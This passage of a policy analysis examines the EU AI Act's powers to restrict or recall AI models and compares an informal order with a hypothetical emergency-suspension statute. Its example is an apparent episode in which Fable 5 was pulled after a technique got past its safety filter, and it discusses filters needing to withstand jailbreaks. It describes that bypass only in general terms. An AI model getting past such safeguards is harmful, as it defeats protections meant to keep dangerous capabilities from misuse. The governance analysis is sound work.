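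Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no separate threshold for a recall, which, like any other measure, must be "necessary and appropriate". EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would have trouble defending a recall if fixing the model would be enough. A developer that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

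The Commission must give the developer exact reasons and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The developer can also go to the EU courts.

#### How a filter counts

If a model's capabilities put it in the systemic-risk category, its developer has the extra duties even if the model has a filter. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so both would presumably fall into this category. But the duties include assessing and reducing the risk, and a filter is one way to reduce it. If the Commission raises a concern, the developer can offer further measures, and the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case.

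The Act's voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed, explains how developers can meet these duties. It suggests safety measures such as filtering requests and replies, and limiting early access to vetted users. The measures have to withstand deliberate attacks such as jailbreaks, and the developer has to allow for the chance that they work less well than expected. If the remaining risk is still unacceptable, the developer should not release the model.

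The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Code is to be read in light of its purpose, particularly assessing and reducing systemic risk. A developer therefore could not satisfy the Code with a filter that met its wording but stopped few attacks. This approach is close to giving developers credit for protection that outsiders have tested, although the Commission does not have to test every filter itself.

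#### National security and the record so far

The EU AI Act leaves national security to the member states and excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It still covers a model sold to the public, even if a spy could misuse it, and the Commission can act on a danger to public security. But if French intelligence discovered that foreign agents were using the model, France would not have to tell the Commission, because the EU treaties let a country withhold information when it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The EU therefore has a testing office and a body that can order limits, but no reliable way to bring secret intelligence into the decision.

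The Commission could not use these enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, a month after Fable 5 returned. No restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model under the Act is publicly known. It is too early to tell whether the Commission could act within days, or whether it would order an American company to withdraw a model over Washington's objections.

### Fable 5 under two designs

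The facts of June can be used to compare an order by letter with an order under a statute. The statute here is hypothetical. It combines Anthropic's idea of an emergency limit that lapses with a deadline for reasons and an appeal:

- A regulator can suspend access to a model for up to seven days if it finds in writing that serious harm is imminent.
- Vetted defenders keep their access unless the finding concerns them.
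- By day 7 the regulator must give full written reasons, with a public version, or the suspension ends.
- The developer can appeal, and a court must rule by day 18. The judges can read secret evidence in private.

| | Order by letter (what happened) | Hypothetical statute |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (13 June) | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are off for everyone | Fable 5 may be off for the public, while most vetted defenders keep Mythos 5 |
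| Day 7 (19 June) | Both models are still off, with no deadline and no public evidence | The regulator publishes reasons or Fable 5 returns |
| Day 18 (30 June) | Commerce lifts the remaining controls after Anthropic tightens the filter | A court has upheld or ended any suspension still in force |

A regulator that shared officials' view of Amazon's technique could have suspended Fable 5 just as quickly, so the public might have noticed little difference on the first day. But the regulator would have had to explain why the harm was imminent, and the suspension would have applied to Americans as well as foreigners, because the technique worked equally well for both.

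Defenders would have been much better off, because if intelligence showed that a partner had ties to China, the regulator could have cut off that partner and let the rest keep Mythos 5.

By day 7, CAISI could probably have repeated Amazon's tests on Fable 5 and several weaker models, and perhaps tried the technique on harder flaws. If the weaker models had done as well, the regulator would have had little reason to continue the restriction, and Fable 5 would have returned 11 days earlier. Otherwise, the regulator would have had a strong case for keeping the model unavailable until Anthropic repaired the filter.

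The outcome on day 18 is harder to predict. If the suspension had continued and Anthropic had built the same improved filter, Fable 5 might have returned on about the same day under either design, but the next developer would have had a published decision to learn from. Anthropic might instead have spent its time on the appeal and put off improving the filter, since it considered the original one adequate.

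The seven-day limit might be too short for CAISI to test harder flaws, and a dangerous model could return before testing was finished. A 14-day limit would reduce that risk, but each false alarm would then keep the model from users for another week. The statute would also have to stop the regulator from issuing a new seven-day suspension on the same evidence.

An appeal helps only if judges are willing to question the government. A court might defer to the government over Fable 5 as the D.C. Circuit did over the Pentagon's exclusion in April, especially if the government showed it secret evidence that Anthropic could not answer. The statute could reduce this problem by letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the evidence and argue against the government in private.
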